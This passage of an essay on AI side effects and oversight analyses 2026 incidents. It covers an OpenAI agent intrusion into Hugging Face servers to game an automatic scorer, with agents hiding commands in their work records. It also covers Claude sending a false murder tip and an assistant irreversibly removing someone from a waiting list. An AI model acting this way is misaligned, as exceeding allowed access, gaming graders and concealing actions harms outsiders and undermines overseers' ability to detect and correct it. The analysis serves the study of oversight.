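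The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems may also have been compromised. Reading a file doesn't change it, so an impact penalty that counted changed files would have missed much of what people objected to.

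One month later, on July 18, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. WADK's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) explains that Claude was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. They did not forbid filling in forms, an example of the old difficulty of listing every side effect an AI should avoid.

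Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, after 72 days, and told the police nine days later. The police then alerted the public (O'Mara, 2026, *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website*). The tip had gone to spam and never reached the homicide investigators, so it probably did not harm the case. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

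The July intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was much more serious. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that between July 11 and 13 its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

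Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. When it announced this on July 16, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not whose. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The day after the announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved, and it said so publicly the next day.

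OpenAI's accounts differ somewhat on who noticed the attack. The first statement, OpenAI (2026), credits Hugging Face with stopping it but adds that OpenAI's security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. According to the later technical report, OpenAI's alert came on July 19, three days after the announcement, and concerned activity in its own systems. Nobody had yet connected that activity with Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

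OpenAI's staff noticed parts of the problem well before July 11 but did not recognize the danger. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late May the company saw models getting out of their test environment and let the evaluation run. On June 27, staff investigated another alert and advised that it was not necessary to stop. On July 5, they took a compromised system offline, but the leaders of incident response did not realize how significant the agents' communication with one another was. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) notes that OpenAI admitted some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

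Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept answers they had not earned. Some agents also tried to conceal what they had done by disguising commands in the records of their own work, and Hochberg reports that they succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts examined. OpenAI observed no attempt that affected the logs its own graders and monitors use.

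This fits part of Hochberg's model. OpenAI's models had never solved 22% of the test's tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) partly attributes the incident to hard tasks without a safe exit. But Hochberg cautions that the incident does not show that earlier penalties had taught the agents to hide. The agents discussed the tampering openly in their reasoning, and an AI trained to evade a monitor of its reasoning would presumably avoid doing that.

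### Would a perception-relative rule have counted them?

The answer depends on whether "can perceive" means actual notice, possible notice or informed objection.

| Incident | Did overseers notice at the time? | Could a specified check have found it? | Would informed people object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Apparently not | Probably, by reviewing the agent's actions | Yes |
| Philadelphia tip | No | Yes, by reviewing Claude's actions | Yes |
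| Hugging Face | Hugging Face did, but OpenAI did not | Yes, with monitoring that OpenAI already used elsewhere | Yes |

Actual notice gives the worst results. If an effect counts only when the developer notices it at the time, none of the three was a side effect when it happened. If later notice also counts, the false tip became a side effect on September 28, although nothing about the tip had changed since July. The Hugging Face intrusion would count as a side effect for the victim several days before it did for OpenAI.

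A rule based on possible notice does much better, since all three cases left records. According to OpenAI's technical report, the guardrails on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, but the company had turned off some safeguards for the test. The rule also has to specify whose records to check. The police had Claude's message, which looked to them like any other vague tip, but Anthropic could see that Claude had never been near the scene. A rule based on what the police could perceive from their website would have excused the message.

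The rule also has to set a time limit for the check. If the limit is a week, a company that reviews its agents' actions every three months could argue that nobody could have known. If the limit is a year, the rule covers all three incidents, but an AI may have done much more by the time anyone acts.

The informed-objection reading covers all three cases without specifying a date or an instrument, but it doesn't settle how bad each one was. Nobody suffered much from a tip that went to spam, yet the police objected strongly, presumably because the next one might reach a detective. Informed people may object to a risk as well as to actual harm, so an overseer who adopts this reading has to decide how to count bad outcomes that did not happen.

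These cases also counter the enforcement argument. Anthropic found the tip more than two months after Claude sent it, too late for any penalty to prevent it. The discovery was still useful because the company could tell the police and change its instructions. Looking through old records for misconduct makes sense only if an agent can break a rule without anyone noticing at the time.

### Incidents that nobody has found

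All three incidents are known because somebody eventually noticed and publicized them. They show that delays of a week to three months can happen even at companies that keep detailed records of what their agents do, but not how often agents cause side effects or what share of those side effects people notice.

Suppose agents cause 100 conspicuous incidents and 100 quiet ones in a year, and people discover 90 of the conspicuous ones and 5 of the quiet ones. Anyone who relied on the public record would conclude that about 95% of incidents are conspicuous, when the true figure is 50%.

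The record also makes delays look shorter than they are. If half of June's incidents come to light after one month and half after twelve, a list compiled in December will contain only the first group. The average delay on the list will be one month, but the true average is six and a half months.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed its models' activity and found that they had also used publicly exposed credentials on other services. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls Hugging Face the most severe case of its kind that the company has identified. Interconnects AI thinks it likely that further incidents have "either not been found or not reported".

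Detecting a side effect doesn't ensure that anyone reports it. Hochberg cites news reports that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks about agents taking over an obscure German wiki before the press revealed it. In medicine, one review from 2000 estimated that between 50% and 96% of harmful events went unreported. When the people in charge already know about a side effect, a duty to report would help more than more monitoring.

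The hardest incidents to find may be small ones that harm an outsider. In August, Australia's cyber security agency (ASD, 2026) described an AI assistant that was asked to book gym classes for its user. It removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval and could not undo this. The other customer might have thought that no place came free. A news report brought this case to light, but most people who lose a place in a queue would probably not suspect an AI.

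### Does fixing visible problems leave the invisible ones?

If people correct only what they notice, the remaining problems will tend to be ones they do not notice. For example, a social network might choose posts by how many clicks they attract. When users come to dislike the results and complain, the company changes the formula. An echo chamber is harder to notice from inside, because each user sees posts they agree with, but people can still recognize it in others. The company will keep making changes until the complaints stop, and then it has no reason to address subtler harms that nobody connects with the network.

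One reply is that people who use AI systems every day will notice even slight faults, and companies that ignore unhappy customers will lose them. Another is that the worst outcomes may be easier to rule out than subtle ones. "Do nothing that almost everyone would strongly object to" is a simpler instruction than "make public debate work well", so an AI might avoid catastrophe even if it has faults nobody has found.

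The first reply is reasonable for harms to users, but it does not cover people who may not know that an AI was involved, such as those who drink from a polluted well or the customer who lost a place on the waiting list. The second reply still requires someone to work out what people would object to if they knew about it.

The argument also doesn't show that fixing visible problems is a mistake. Suppose a cleaning robot has 100 visible faults and 10 hidden ones, and its makers eliminate 90 of the visible ones. Hidden faults rise from 9% of the total to half, but the total falls from 110 to 20. Now suppose the makers rely on penalties, which eliminate only 60 of those 90 faults and make the other 30 harder to see. That leaves 10 visible faults and 40 hidden ones, so the overseers count 10 faults when there are 50.

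How the makers fix a fault therefore matters more than whether they noticed it first. If they penalize the robot when they see solvent in the sink, it may start pouring solvent behind the building. If they instead replace the solvent with soap and water, they also protect the well, even if they never knew it was at risk.
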